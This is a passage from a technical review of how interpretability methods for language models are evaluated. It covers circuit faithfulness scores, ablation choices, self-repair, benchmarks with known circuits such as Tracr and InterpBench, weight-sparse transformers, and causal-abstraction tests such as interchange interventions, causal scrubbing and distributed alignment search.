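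| Ablation used for $F$ | Pairs misranked | Median loss in $Q$ when misranked | Pairs misranked with a loss of at least 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling | 5.7% | 1.0 points | 0.7% |
| Mean | 15.5% | 3.0 points | 5.9% |
| Zero | 32.1% | 14.1 points | 21.0% |

Random edits might produce circuits that no one would propose, so Geng and colleagues also compared the outputs of real discovery methods. They ran each method 30 times per task and extracted circuits of the same size as the reference circuit. Under resampling on the human-found tasks, faithfulness misranked 13.2% of the pairs from a mask-learning method, 15.9% from EAP, 20.6% from ACDC and 24.4% from EAP-IG. The average loss was between 0.9 and 2 points. EAP-IG's high rate seems less alarming because its circuits averaged 98.1% on $Q$ for IOI and 99.7% for Greater-Than, so there was little difference between them for a score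 to detect.

### Context distortion

Geng and colleagues attribute misranking to what they call context distortion. When an experimenter ablates everything outside a small circuit, most of the signals its components receive are replaced with values from another prompt, replaced with an average, or removed. The components keep their weights but compute on inputs they would not receive in the intact model. One circuit may score higher than another because these inputs disrupt its output less, even if it is no better an account of how the model normally works.

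To test this explanation, they selected 100 misranked pairs from the discovery methods' outputs. Each pair had a loss of at least half a point, and faithfulness misranked it on two separate sets of prompts. They then restored some of the intact model's signals on connections outside the circuits, without changing the circuits, and checked whether the circuit with the better $Q$ now scored higher on faithfulness. For each pair, they tried up to 50 selections of signals, from 80% of the eligible receiving components down to 5%.

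In 96 of the 100 cases, at least one selection reversed the ranking on both the prompts used for the search and held-out prompts. In 60 cases, a selection at the 5% level was enough, which typically meant restoring inputs to a single component.

This is good evidence that the ranking depends on the context, but weaker evidence that a more natural context corrects the ranking, because the search had up to 50 chances to flip a comparison with two possible winners. Geng and colleagues ran no random controls. Running the same search on correctly ranked pairs would show how often restored signals make a ranking wrong. The restored signals may also give a circuit information that it could not compute itself, so Geng and colleagues present restoration as a diagnostic, not a new score.

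### What counts as the better circuit

$Q$ also comes from an ablated model, always with resampled signals outside the circuit. The jump to 53.4% on Greater-Than therefore shows that zero ablation and resampling give conflicting results about which circuits are good. We can conclude that zero ablation is at fault only if we trust resampling. There is some reason to trust it, since $Q$ generally fell as Geng and colleagues replaced more of the reference circuit. On IOI, it fell from 99% for the original circuit to an average of 48% with three-quarters of the edges exchanged.

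A circuit can also match the model's top answer but be further from its full distribution than a circuit that gets the top answer wrong. Suppose the full model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.60, "John" 0.30 and all other words together 0.10. One circuit gives 0.44, 0.46 and 0.10, and another gives 0.95, 0.01 and 0.04. If we treat the other words as a single outcome, the first circuit has a KL divergence of about 0.06 and the wrong top answer, while the second has a divergence of about 0.84 and the right one. The first therefore scores better on faithfulness and the second on $Q$. If the explanation is supposed to cover how confident the model is, faithfulness is the more sensible measure.

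Geng and colleagues repeated the comparison with logit and probability differences and still found misranking, but the choice of metric changed which tests looked bad. On IOI, the zero-ablation test misranked 19.5% of the altered pairs with KL divergence and 79% with the logit difference, so choosing the lower-scoring circuit would have worked better with the logit difference.

Many of the losses in $Q$ are tiny. Each test prompt was run with three different sets of replacement signals, which gives 300 answers on IOI, so a median loss of one point corresponds to three answers. Faithfulness and $Q$ were also measured on different prompts, so sampling error alone could reverse the order of many pairs this close together.

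A higher $Q$ also doesn't mean that a circuit is closer to the true mechanism. In one InterpBench model, the known circuit matched the full model's answers 97.8% of the time, while 30 circuits found by EAP-IG averaged 100%. Under zero ablation, the known circuit scored higher on faithfulness than all 30, and the study counts all 30 comparisons as misrankings. Geng and colleagues state that they show a failure to rank circuits by behaviour, not a failure to identify the mechanism.

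A narrower result holds despite these objections. Even when the score and the yardstick both use resampling, the circuit with the better faithfulness score is sometimes five or more points worse on the yardstick. This happened in about 0.7% of the human-suite pairs, both for the altered circuits and for those found by discovery methods. Such cases are rare, but they are hard to explain by a few changed answers. With mean or zero ablation, serious disagreements are common enough that a ranking under one ablation can't be assumed to hold under another. A small lead in faithfulness is therefore a poor reason to prefer one circuit to another of the same size.

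### Self-repair

Ablation can also trigger self-repair, in which other components perform a function they normally do not. For example, the Backup Name Movers take over when the Name Movers are ablated.

A main head might add 2.0 to the logit difference while a backup head in a later layer adds 0.1. The backup mostly attends to tokens other than "Mary" while the main head's output is in the residual stream. When an experimenter ablates the main head, the backup's input changes, so it attends to "Mary" and adds 1.8 instead. The total falls from 2.1 to 1.8, so the main head appears to contribute only 0.3. Ablating only the main head's direct connection to the output, with the backup held at its usual value, would lower the total by the full 2.0.

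Self-repair can happen without a dedicated backup. The model normalises the stream before using it, so removing one large term can increase the influence of the others. A later head that usually suppresses the ablated head's answer may also suppress it less once that answer is weaker.

A method that ablates one component at a time, with a cut-off of 0.5, would discard both heads in this example, because the main head's measured effect is only 0.3 and the backup's is 0.1. A method that removes components cumulatively would keep one of them, and the order in which it tests them determines which. ACDC works back from the output, so it would test the backup first and discard it. It would then keep the main head, which no longer has a replacement. The resulting circuit is faithful but leaves out the backup, the kind of omission that Wang and colleagues' completeness test is designed to detect.

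Testing in the opposite order would be worse. The method would discard the main head, which would make the backup indispensable, so it would keep the backup instead. The circuit would recover 1.8 of the original 2.1, or 86%, using a head that adds almost nothing in the intact model. The context distortion here occurs because the test itself activates the backup that produces the score.

### Comparing a circuit with chance

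Researchers have proposed several ways to improve these tests, each addressing a different weakness. One weakness is that a faithfulness score has no obvious pass mark. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* provides one through statistical tests, which Shi and colleagues applied to six circuits: IOI, Greater-Than, Docstring, an induction circuit that continues repeated sequences, and two circuits compiled into small models.

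The equivalence test counts how often the circuit scores higher than the full model. If the two are interchangeable, this should happen on about half the prompts, and the test accepts anything from 40% to 60%. Both circuits from compiled models passed, and all four from trained models failed. However, the test ignores the size of the differences, so it would pass a circuit that scores far above the model on half the prompts and far below it on the other half.

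The independence test removes the circuit and checks whether the rest of the network still does well on the prompts where the full model does well. If it does, some task information lies outside the circuit. Among the four circuits from trained models, only the induction circuit passed.

To test minimality, Shi and colleagues added random paths to the circuit, assumed that these were useless, and measured the effect of removing one of the added edges. Removing a real edge should have a larger effect than removing most of the added ones. The induction and Docstring circuits passed this test, but IOI and Greater-Than did not. Removing about 20% of the IOI edges or half of the Greater-Than edges barely changed faithfulness. Some of the apparently unnecessary IOI edges may belong to backup heads, which would appear idle in this test because it removes edges one at a time. Wang and colleagues'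 version of minimality avoids this problem by removing other components first.

Two looser tests compare a circuit with random ones. In the first, the IOI and Greater-Than circuits were each significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model, which rules out luck as an explanation for their scores. In the second, removing any of the four circuits did more damage than removing random edges from the rest of the model.

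But in the removal tests on IOI and Greater-Than, replacing the entire model's signals by resampling surprisingly did less damage than replacing only the circuit's. This is probably because a fully resampled model gives a coherent answer to the counterfactual prompt, while a partly resampled one combines signals from two prompts. The pattern disappeared under zero ablation, and Shi and colleagues conclude that removal alone cannot establish a circuit's quality.

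These tests therefore help with chance and redundancy, but their results still depend on the ablation. Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the data did not reveal a difference. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often a bad circuit would pass.

### Looking at the worst inputs

An average can hide prompts on which a circuit fails completely. For each of three circuits, *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) paired 1,000 prompts with 1,000 counterfactual inputs and calculated the KL divergence for all million pairs.

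| Circuit | Mean KL | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| IOI | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |

Greater-Than had the mildest failures. Its worst cases arose from pairing a late year such as 94, which leaves few valid completions, with the counterfactual year 01, which allows almost any. Even in the ten worst cases, the circuit and the full model had the same top answer.

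For IOI, the worst cases often involved a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts of GPT-2 outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. The method is useful because it provides a list of specific prompts on which to look for missing components.

The Docstring failures are harder to interpret. Seven of the ten worst cases used the same counterfactual input, a function with an argument called "file", and the circuit tended to predict "file" even though the original prompt did not contain it. These failures show that components outside the circuit can influence the answer, but not that they matter on the original prompt, because the test inserted their signals from a different one.

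The IOI figures also need careful interpretation. The original test changed only the names, whereas uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also allowed the object and the place to differ. A circuit meant to choose between two names could then receive signals about a different object or place. Worst-case testing corrects for averaging over prompts, but it can make the effects of unsuitable replacement signals more prominent.

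### Choosing a less disruptive replacement

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways in which ablating a component can hurt a model. Ablation can delete information that the component carried about the prompt, which is the effect the experimenter wants to measure. The replacement signal can also insert misleading information, which the paper calls spoofing. The "file" argument and the wrong sport look like examples of spoofing.

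Their method replaces a component's output with a single constant $a^*$, the same for every prompt, chosen to keep the ablated model as close as possible to the original:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathcal{L}(M_A(x,a),\, M(x))\big]$$

Here $M(x)$ is the full model's output on prompt $x$, $M_A(x,a)$ is its output with component $A$ set to $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference between them. In practice, Li and Janson start with $a$ as the component's average output and improve it by gradient descent.

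A constant contains no information about the individual prompt, so substituting one deletes that information completely. The best constant also does the least damage of any replacement chosen without regard to the prompt. Zero and mean ablation use constants too, so neither can do less damage than the best one. Drawing a replacement from a random prompt amounts to using many constants in turn, so its expected loss is an average of their losses and cannot be lower than the minimum. Any extra damage from these methods must therefore come from spoofing.

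On IOI, the median component's loss under optimal ablation was 11% of its loss under zero ablation, 18% of its loss under resampling from a random prompt, and 33% of its loss under mean ablation. By this reasoning, at least two-thirds of the importance that the older methods assign to a typical component is an artefact of the replacement. Optimal ablation also came closest to ranking components as matched counterfactual prompts do, with a rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.83 for mean ablation and 0.59 for zero ablation. Unlike matched prompts, it does not require writing a suitable counterfactual for each task.

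Li and Janson report that optimal ablation also leads to smaller circuits with lower loss. Optimal values perform poorly in MIB, but this does not contradict their finding, because MIB tests circuits with counterfactual signals.

Optimal ablation does not solve self-repair and may make it worse. Training selects the constant that gives the lowest loss after all later components have responded. If some constant causes a backup head to take over, training will tend to select it, and the main head will look even less important than it does under ordinary ablation. When an experimenter trains constants for everything outside a circuit, those constants can also adjust the inputs of the retained components to suit the task. The circuit then runs under favourable conditions that may differ from those in the intact model.

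## Models built so that the circuit is known

Nobody knows for certain which circuit GPT-2 uses for IOI, so a test on GPT-2 can only compare outputs. To test a discovery method against a correct answer, researchers build a transformer that runs a circuit they chose and check whether the method finds it. They either write the weights directly from a program or train a network to follow the program's steps.

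### Compiling a program into weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler of the same name that turns programs in a small language called RASP into transformers by writing their weights directly. Every RASP variable holds one value per token position, and the language's operations match what a transformer's components can do. Elementwise operations compute each position's value separately, as an MLP does. A "select" operation chooses which positions each position reads from, and an "aggregate" operation averages the values there, as an attention head does in combining these two steps.

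The main example calculates what fraction of the tokens up to each position are "x":

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The program marks each "x" with a 1 and every other token with a 0, selects the current position and all earlier ones, and averages the marks over that selection. For the input "x a c x", the variables take these values:

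| Token | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `is_x` | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| `frac_prevs` | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Tracr compiles the program in six steps:

1. Trace the program into a graph. Here `is_x` depends on the tokens, and `frac_prevs` depends on `is_x` and the positions.
2. Work out every value that each variable could take.
3. Convert each operation into a component. The comparison with "x" becomes an MLP. The selection and the averaging become one attention head, in which the selection determines the queries and keys and the averaging determines the values and output.
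4. Assign the components to layers, so that each comes after the ones it depends on.
5. Give every variable its own dimensions of the residual stream.
6. Fill in the weight matrices.

The compiled model has two layers and a 14-dimensional residual stream. Twelve dimensions hold the input embedding, and the other two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`. The first layer's MLP writes `is_x`, and the second layer's attention head reads it and writes `frac_prevs`. The first layer's attention and the second layer's MLP do nothing and exist only because the architecture requires them.

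The program determines the known circuit, which has five edges if the head's queries, keys and values are counted separately: from the input to the MLP, from the input to the head's queries, from the input to the head's keys, from the MLP to the head's values, and from the head to the output.

The correct circuit depends on the ablation, as it does for the compiled model that Miller and colleagues discuss. The edges into the queries and keys carry only positions and constants, so a circuit can omit them if it is tested by resampling from prompts of equal length.

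Compiled weights differ greatly from trained ones. Most are zero, every variable keeps its own dimensions through all the layers, and each dimension has a readable meaning. A method that only listed the nonzero weights would recover the whole circuit of a compiled model but be useless on GPT-2. RASP cannot express components that make a word somewhat more or less likely, as the Name Movers do. For these reasons, Lindner and colleagues regard success on compiled models as "a minimum bar" for a method.

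They tried to make the models more realistic by compressing the residual stream into fewer dimensions. They trained one matrix to do this, froze all other weights, and penalised differences from the original model's output and layer outputs. Six dimensions were enough for the fraction program. But a compressed model that sorts numbers changed its method despite the penalty on internal differences. It reached nearly perfect accuracy, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's. The original used a separate dimension for each position a token could move to, while the compressed model seems to have used a single number.

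### Training a network to follow a program

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *INTERPBENCH*, train an ordinary transformer to carry out a compiled program. They assign each component of the compiled model to a component in the same layer of the new one, and leave some attention heads unassigned. They train the new model using interchange interventions, which patch a component's output on a source input $s$ into a run on a base input $b$.

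Suppose the fraction program's base input is "x a c x" and its source input is "a a x x". If the experimenter swaps in the source's value of `is_x`, the program outputs 0, 0, 1/3, 1/2. The trained transformer should give the same output when the experimenter makes the matching swap in the MLP assigned to `is_x`. If the experimenter swaps an unassigned head instead, the output should stay at 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

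Three losses express these requirements:

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathcal{L}_{\text{behaviour}} &= \ell\big(M^L(b),\; y_b\big)\\
\mathcal{L}_{\text{IIT}} &= \ell\big(\mathrm{Int}(M^L, b, s, \Pi(V)),\; \mathrm{Int}(M^H, b, s, V)\big)\\
\mathcal{L}_{\text{strict}} &= \ell\big(\mathrm{Int}(M^L, b, s, U),\; y_b\big)
\end{aligned}$$

$M^H$ is the program, $M^L$ is the transformer being trained, and $y_b$ is the correct answer for the base input. $\mathrm{Int}$ is the output after a swap, $V$ is a variable in the program, $\Pi(V)$ is the set of components assigned to $V$, and $U$ is an unassigned component. The error function $\ell$ is cross-entropy for categories and squared error for numbers.

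The first two losses make up interchange intervention training (IIT), which Geiger and colleagues had introduced earlier. Gupta and colleagues added the third, the strictness loss, and call the result strict IIT, or SIIT. IIT alone never tests the unassigned components, so they can still affect the output. Suppose a network should compute $3x+2$ and outputs $A + B - C$, where $A = 3x+2$ is assigned and $B = x$ and $C = x$ are not. On a base input of 1 it correctly answers 5, and swapping $A$ for its value on a source input of 5 gives 17, as the program predicts, so the network satisfies IIT. But swapping only $B$ changes the answer from 5 to 9, so $B$ influences the output despite being outside the circuit, which the strictness loss penalises.

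InterpBench contains 86 models, 85 of which are based on programs. Gupta and colleagues generated 26 of the programs with GPT-4 and took 59 from TracrBench, a collection of Tracr programs that Thurnherr and Scheurer released in 2024. The remaining model performs IOI with a simplified circuit of three parts: one finds the repeated name, one passes that information on, and one raises the logits of the other names. This model has six layers of four heads each, and each part of the circuit occupies a whole layer.

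The published evaluation covers the IOI model and 16 of the others. Gupta and colleagues swapped components one at a time and counted how often the answer changed. No component outside the circuit changed more than 9% of the answers, and in 13 of the 17 models the largest such effect rounds to zero. Models trained with ordinary IIT often had influential components outside the circuit.

### Precision, recall and AUROC

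When the circuit is known, a benchmark can mark each edge that a method proposes as right or wrong. Precision is the share of those edges that are in the known circuit, and recall is the share of the known circuit's edges that the method proposed.

For example, a model might have ten edges, three of them in the known circuit. A method scores all ten, and the true edges rank 1st, 3rd and 7th. Keeping the top four gives two true edges and two false ones, for a precision of 50% and a recall of 67%. Keeping the top seven raises recall to 100% but lowers precision to 43%.

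AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, removes the need to choose a cut-off. The curve plots recall against the share of false edges kept as the cut-off moves. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen true edge outranks a randomly chosen false one. The example has three true edges and seven false ones, which make 3 × 7 = 21 pairs. The true edge in 1st place outranks all seven false edges, the one in 3rd outranks six, and the one in 7th outranks three. The AUROC is therefore 16/21, or 0.76. A perfect ranking scores 1, and random rankings average 0.5.

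AUROC can make a method look better than it is when true edges are rare. If only ten of a model's 1,000 edges are true and a method ranks them 41st to 50th, its AUROC is still 0.96. But its top 40 edges are all false, and the precision of its top 50 is only 20%.

### How discovery methods rank

Gupta and colleagues compared five methods by their edge AUROC on the 16 main models. ACDC and EAP-IG did best, with no significant difference between them. Subnetwork probing, which learns masks, came close behind when it masked edges but did worse when it masked whole components. Plain EAP was clearly the weakest. A randomly chosen AUROC from ACDC's results would be higher than one from EAP's 91% of the time. Against edge-level subnetwork probing the figure is 54%, a trivial advantage even though it was statistically significant.

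Conmy and colleagues compared ACDC with component-level subnetwork probing, mainly on circuits that people had found by hand, and could not tell which was better. On InterpBench, where the circuits are known, ACDC was clearly better (p ≈ 0.0004).

EAP's poor result may be partly due to how Gupta and colleagues built the models. They trained each one until it passed every intervention test on the validation data, and found that its gradients were very small. EAP relies on a single gradient, so this could hurt it in a way that ordinary models would not. On GPT-2, an ordinary model, EAP gets an excellent CMD, MIB's measure of how far a method's circuits are from the full model's behaviour.

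MIB includes one InterpBench model, so we can compare a method's recovery of a known circuit with its CMD on GPT-2. The figures below come from Arad and colleagues. Higher AUROC and lower CMD are better.

| Method | Ablation used to score edges | AUROC, known circuit | CMD, GPT-2 on IOI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | none | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| EAP | mean | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| EAP | optimal | 0.77 | 0.30 |
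| EAP | counterfactual | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | counterfactual | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG-activations | counterfactual | 0.81 | 0.03 |

EAP-IG-inputs does far better than EAP with mean ablation on CMD but somewhat worse on AUROC. Comparing EAP with mean ablation to EAP with counterfactual ablation is cleaner, because only the ablation differs. Switching to counterfactual ablation greatly improves the CMD but slightly lowers the AUROC. Much of the gain in CMD therefore seems to come from using the same ablation as the test, which is a reason not to treat a good CMD as evidence that a method has found the mechanism.

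They are not strong evidence, though. The two columns describe different networks, so a method could suit one and not the other. EAP-IG-activations does well in both, so there is no general trade-off. The AUROC gap of 0.07 is also small for a single model, since chance alone put the random ranking 0.06 away from its expected score of 0.5. On this model, plain EAP with counterfactual signals slightly beats EAP-IG-inputs, whereas across Gupta and colleagues' 16 models, EAP-IG would beat EAP in 89% of random pairings. A proper test would compute both measures on each of many models.

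### How well known is the known circuit?

These scores assume that training installed the intended circuit and nothing else. Gupta and colleagues' own checks give some reason for doubt.

The strictness loss allows a component outside the circuit to add the same signal on every input, because swapping in that signal from another input changes nothing. Setting the component's output to zero removes the signal. In a model that compares the numbers of opening and closing tokens, zeroing the median component outside the circuit changed 75% of the answers. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits may not be "entirely true", but point out that researchers widely consider zero ablation unreliable.

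The usual faithfulness test, which replaces everything outside the circuit with its average at once, gave stranger results. Two of the 16 models kept perfect accuracy. A model that repeats tokens in a cascading pattern fell to 64% accuracy, although replacing any single outside component with its average had no measurable effect. The fraction program did worst, with 0% accuracy when an answer had to be within 0.05 of the original. Its accuracy reached 84% only when answers could be off by as much as 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1.

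A circuit that researchers built themselves can fail a standard test of whether it is correct. Gupta and colleagues' explanation is, in effect, that replacing many signals at once distorts the context in which the circuit operates. If so, the labels are right and the test is flawed. But the components outside the circuit could also have a joint effect that none of them has alone. Constant signals can't easily explain the drop, because replacing a constant with its average leaves it unchanged.

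Evan Anders and Adrià Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits*, had worried about the second possibility. They speculate that spare heads could duplicate the circuit's work, with a later MLP discarding the output of whichever head differs from the rest. The original strictness loss would miss this because it swaps only one outside component at a time. Their version swaps each outside component with a probability of 50%, so several usually change together. Gupta and colleagues adopted it for the 69 models they added after the main evaluation. It should make hidden backups less likely, though it covers only the inputs and combinations sampled during training.

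The labels can also include too many components. One InterpBench model copies its input, and its known circuit includes a component whose activations could be swapped for those from another input with no effect. Setting them to zero changed about 35% of the answers, so the component seems to supply a constant. It would be reasonable for a discovery method that uses resampling to omit this component, but doing so would lower its measured recall.

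There is less evidence for the edge labels than for the component labels. When Gupta and colleagues isolated a circuit, they kept its components and every connection between them, so a wrong label on one of those connections would not have affected the result. The interventions in training also replace a component's whole output, so they test individual edges only indirectly. Edge AUROC is still calculated as if every edge label were correct.

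The training does not constrain how the network uses queries, keys and values inside an attention head, so Gupta and colleagues count the whole head as found if a method picks any of the three. Applied to the IOI circuit in GPT-2, this rule would give a full score to an account in which the S-Inhibition signal enters the Name Movers through their values, even though Wang and colleagues found that it enters through their queries.

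The known circuit is unique only at the level of detail its designers specified. Anders and Garriga-Alonso give the example of adding three numbers, which a model could do in one step or by adding two and then the third. If the program has a single variable for the sum, training only requires the component assigned to it to produce that sum. The component may compute the sum either way, and both ways count as the known circuit.

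### From small models to natural ones

Gupta and colleagues tested how realistic their SIIT models are by comparing them with ordinary transformers trained on the same tasks. For the fraction program, they compared the distribution of weights in an MLP matrix. The KL divergence from the ordinary model was 0.16 for the SIIT model and 6.87 for the compiled one. They also ran ACDC at a range of thresholds, ablated what it rejected, and recorded the accuracy. Averaged over five tasks, these accuracies correlated with the ordinary models' at 0.80 for the SIIT models and 0.57 for the compiled ones.

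This makes SIIT models a clear improvement on Tracr's. But the ordinary models in the comparison are just as small and also perform only one task each, so the result does not show that SIIT models resemble a language model. GPT-2's computation is far more spread out. Swapping the median component changed 99% of the answers for the InterpBench IOI circuit, but only 1.4% for Wang and colleagues' circuit in GPT-2. A component is much harder to find when swapping it alone changes so few answers.

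Many of the circuits are also very simple. Tracr compiles elementwise operations, such as squaring or doubling each number in a list, into a single MLP. In eight of the 16 main models, all components in the circuit have the same effect as one another under mean ablation, and likewise under zero ablation, which suggests that these circuits contain just one component. Such a model can test whether a method finds the right component, but it is a poor test of whether the method can trace how components work together. Anders and Garriga-Alonso reviewed the 17 models public at the time and concluded that some did not work as intended and others had memorised their answers. They considered five the most robust, including the fraction program.

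Gupta and colleagues call InterpBench a worst-case test and argue that a method that fails on it will not give faithful results on state-of-the-art language models. That claim is too strong if EAP failed because of the very small gradients, since a method could then fail on InterpBench for a reason that does not apply elsewhere. A method that succeeds on InterpBench may still fail on GPT-2, because InterpBench's models lack the redundancy and crowding that make GPT-2 hard to interpret.

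Anders and Garriga-Alonso tried to add some of that crowding. They built models that perform four tasks, with a token at the start of the input indicating which one to perform. The tasks are checking whether parentheses balance, checking whether there are more left parentheses than right ones, deleting consecutive repeats, and deleting any token that has appeared before. Each task has its own known circuit, but the circuits pass through the same MLPs. They hoped that individual neurons would come to serve unrelated purposes, as they do in language models, but ran out of time to check whether this happened.

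If training did install the expected features, the models could be used to test sparse autoencoders, which try to separate overlapping signals. But Anders and Garriga-Alonso point out that if an autoencoder failed to find those features, either the autoencoder or the training could be at fault.

### Small circuits that no one specified

Another approach is to let the model learn its own solutions, which means the correct circuit is not known in advance. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has only a few connections to trace.

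They then looked for circuits on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing code. For each task, they learned a mask that removed as many parts of the model as possible while keeping the loss at a set level. They froze the removed parts at their average values. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from dense models with a similar loss on ordinary code.

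One circuit selects a single or double quotation mark to close a string. It has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and a node can be as small as one neuron or one channel of an attention head. An early MLP produces two signals, one that marks any opening quotation mark and another that is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal as a key to find the opening mark and the second as a value to copy its type.

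A researcher can read such a circuit in full, but being small doesn't make it the correct answer, as a Tracr program is. Gao and colleagues found it by pruning a trained model, so it depends on the mean ablation and the target loss. They say that mean ablation is an imperfect measure of faithfulness and that full confidence would require a more demanding test. Using these circuits to score other discovery methods would therefore compare those methods with pruning, rather than with a known answer.

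Sparse networks offer a good check on a circuit that needs no ablation. In one task, the model has to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is nested. The circuit for this task estimates nesting depth by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far. If the full model works the same way, a very long list should dilute the average and make the model treat a nested list as flat. Gao and colleagues tested this on the complete, unpruned model, and it failed as predicted. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake, so the finding may apply beyond sparse networks.

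*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights rather than whole circuits. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models have an understandable role of their own, far more than in dense models. The same weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each, so its role may change between tasks.

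Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense ones of similar ability, so Gao and colleagues do not expect to build a frontier model this way. They have instead begun to connect sparse models to existing dense ones, by training a sparse model together with learned maps, called bridges, that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and applied the translated change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A second attempt, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

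## Testing whether a hidden vector carries a named variable

A circuit identifies the parts of a network that produce a behaviour, but researchers usually also want to know what the signals between those parts mean. They might claim that a certain vector records whether an addition has a 1 to carry. Causal abstraction is a framework for testing such claims. The researcher writes a simple algorithm with named variables, matches each variable to part of the network, and checks whether changing the variable and changing the matching part lead to the same output. Gupta and colleagues trained the InterpBench models so that these outputs would match. Usually the network already exists, so the researcher has to find the matching part, if there is one.

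Let $\mathcal{A}$ be the algorithm, $V$ one of its variables, $\mathcal{N}$ the network, and $\Pi_V$ the part of a hidden vector that should carry $V$. Both run on a base input $b$, except that $V$ and $\Pi_V$ take the values they have on a source input $s$. The claim about $V$ is correct if

$$\mathcal{N}\big(b;\ \Pi_V \leftarrow \Pi_V(s)\big) = \mathcal{A}\big(b;\ V \leftarrow V(s)\big) \quad \text{for all } b \text{ and } s.$$

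*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes several versions of this definition. In Beckers and Halpern's strict 2019 version, every variable has its own neurons. A looser version first transforms the hidden vector with an invertible function, called an alignment map, and gives each variable its own coordinates in the transformed vector. In practice, researchers also test only values that real inputs produce, rather than every value a variable could take.

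### Swapping the carry

For MIB's two-digit addition task, Mueller and colleagues propose an algorithm that adds the ones digits and the tens digits separately. A variable called "carry" is 1 if the ones digits sum to 10 or more, and 0 otherwise. The algorithm adds the carry to the tens sum and then appends the last digit of the ones sum.

In 27 + 64, the ones digits sum to 11, so the carry is 1 and the answer is 91. In 18 + 11, the carry is 0. If the algorithm runs on 27 + 64 but takes its carry from 18 + 11, it outputs 81. If a hidden vector in the network encodes the carry, the network should also output 81 when an experimenter runs it on 27 + 64 but replaces that vector with its value from 18 + 11.

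Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. The last column below contains made-up results for one candidate part of a vector.

| Base | Source | Carry, base → source | Algorithm after swap | Network after swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 + 64 = 91 | 18 + 11 | 1 → 0 | 81 | 81 |
| 23 + 45 = 68 | 17 + 25 | 0 → 1 | 78 | 68 |
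| 17 + 25 = 42 | 38 + 46 | 1 → 1 | 42 | 42 |
| 12 + 34 = 46 | 21 + 53 | 0 → 0 | 46 | 46 |

Three of the four outputs match, so the IIA is 75%. But a swap with no effect would score 50%, because the carry stays the same in the last two rows. In MIB, half of the addition pairs are random and the other half require the output to change, which lowers the score for a swap with no effect to about 25%. Mueller and colleagues also drop every example on which the model gets the base or the source problem wrong, so the score applies only to how the model reaches correct answers.

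### Testing a whole hypothesis at once

An interchange intervention usually tests one variable without intervening on the rest of the network. Causal scrubbing, which Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues introduced in 2022, tests a complete hypothesis by replacing every signal with one that should be equivalent if the hypothesis is true.

Suppose the hypothesis is that one component holds the carry, a second holds the last digit of the ones sum, a third holds the tens sum, and no other component matters. To scrub the model on 27 + 64, the experimenter replaces:

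1. the first component's output with its output on another problem that has a carry, such as 35 + 48;
2. the second's with its output on another problem whose ones sum ends in 1, such as 13 + 58;
3. the third's with its output on another problem whose tens digits sum to 8, such as 52 + 34;
4. every other component's output with its output on a random problem.

If the hypothesis is right, the model still answers 91. The same rule applies to each component's inputs. If the first component is supposed to work out the carry from the ones digits alone, its other inputs also come from random problems. The score is how much of the model's performance remains, averaged over many such replacements.

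Causal scrubbing and interchange interventions detect different mistakes. If a hypothesis gives a role to a component that does nothing, scrubbing that component does no harm, so the mistake goes unnoticed. An interchange intervention would reveal it, because swapping the component's output would never change the answer. But if two components both hold the carry and either one is enough, swapping only one might have no effect, even though a hypothesis that names both is correct and would survive scrubbing.

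A vague hypothesis also passes scrubbing more easily than a precise one. If the hypothesis is that every component matters and depends on the whole input, the experimenter has nothing to replace and the score is perfect. A score therefore means little unless we know how much the hypothesis rules out. As with faithfulness, the average score can be high even when the hypothesis fails on individual prompts.

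Choosing replacements that share one variable can also preserve others. Problems with a carry tend to have larger ones digits, so a component that tracks the rough size of those digits instead of the carry would keep much of its information. Context distortion can also make a correct hypothesis fail, because the scrubbed model combines signals from many different problems.

### Learning where a variable is

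Both tests require a candidate part of the network. The simplest candidate is a single neuron, but networks often spread a variable over many neurons. Suppose a hidden vector has two neurons, and a later layer uses their sum for one variable and their difference for another. The vector is (3, 1) on the base input and (1, 5) on the source input. Replacing just one neuron's base value with its source value changes both variables. Replacing only the component along the direction (1, 1) gives (4, 2), which has the source's sum of 6 and the base's difference of 2.

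Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues developed, finds such directions by training:

1. Choose a variable, a layer and token position, and a number of dimensions $k$.
2. Start with a random orthogonal matrix $R$, which rotates the hidden vector without stretching it. The first $k$ coordinates after rotation stand for the variable.
3. Run the network on a base and a source input, and rotate both hidden vectors.
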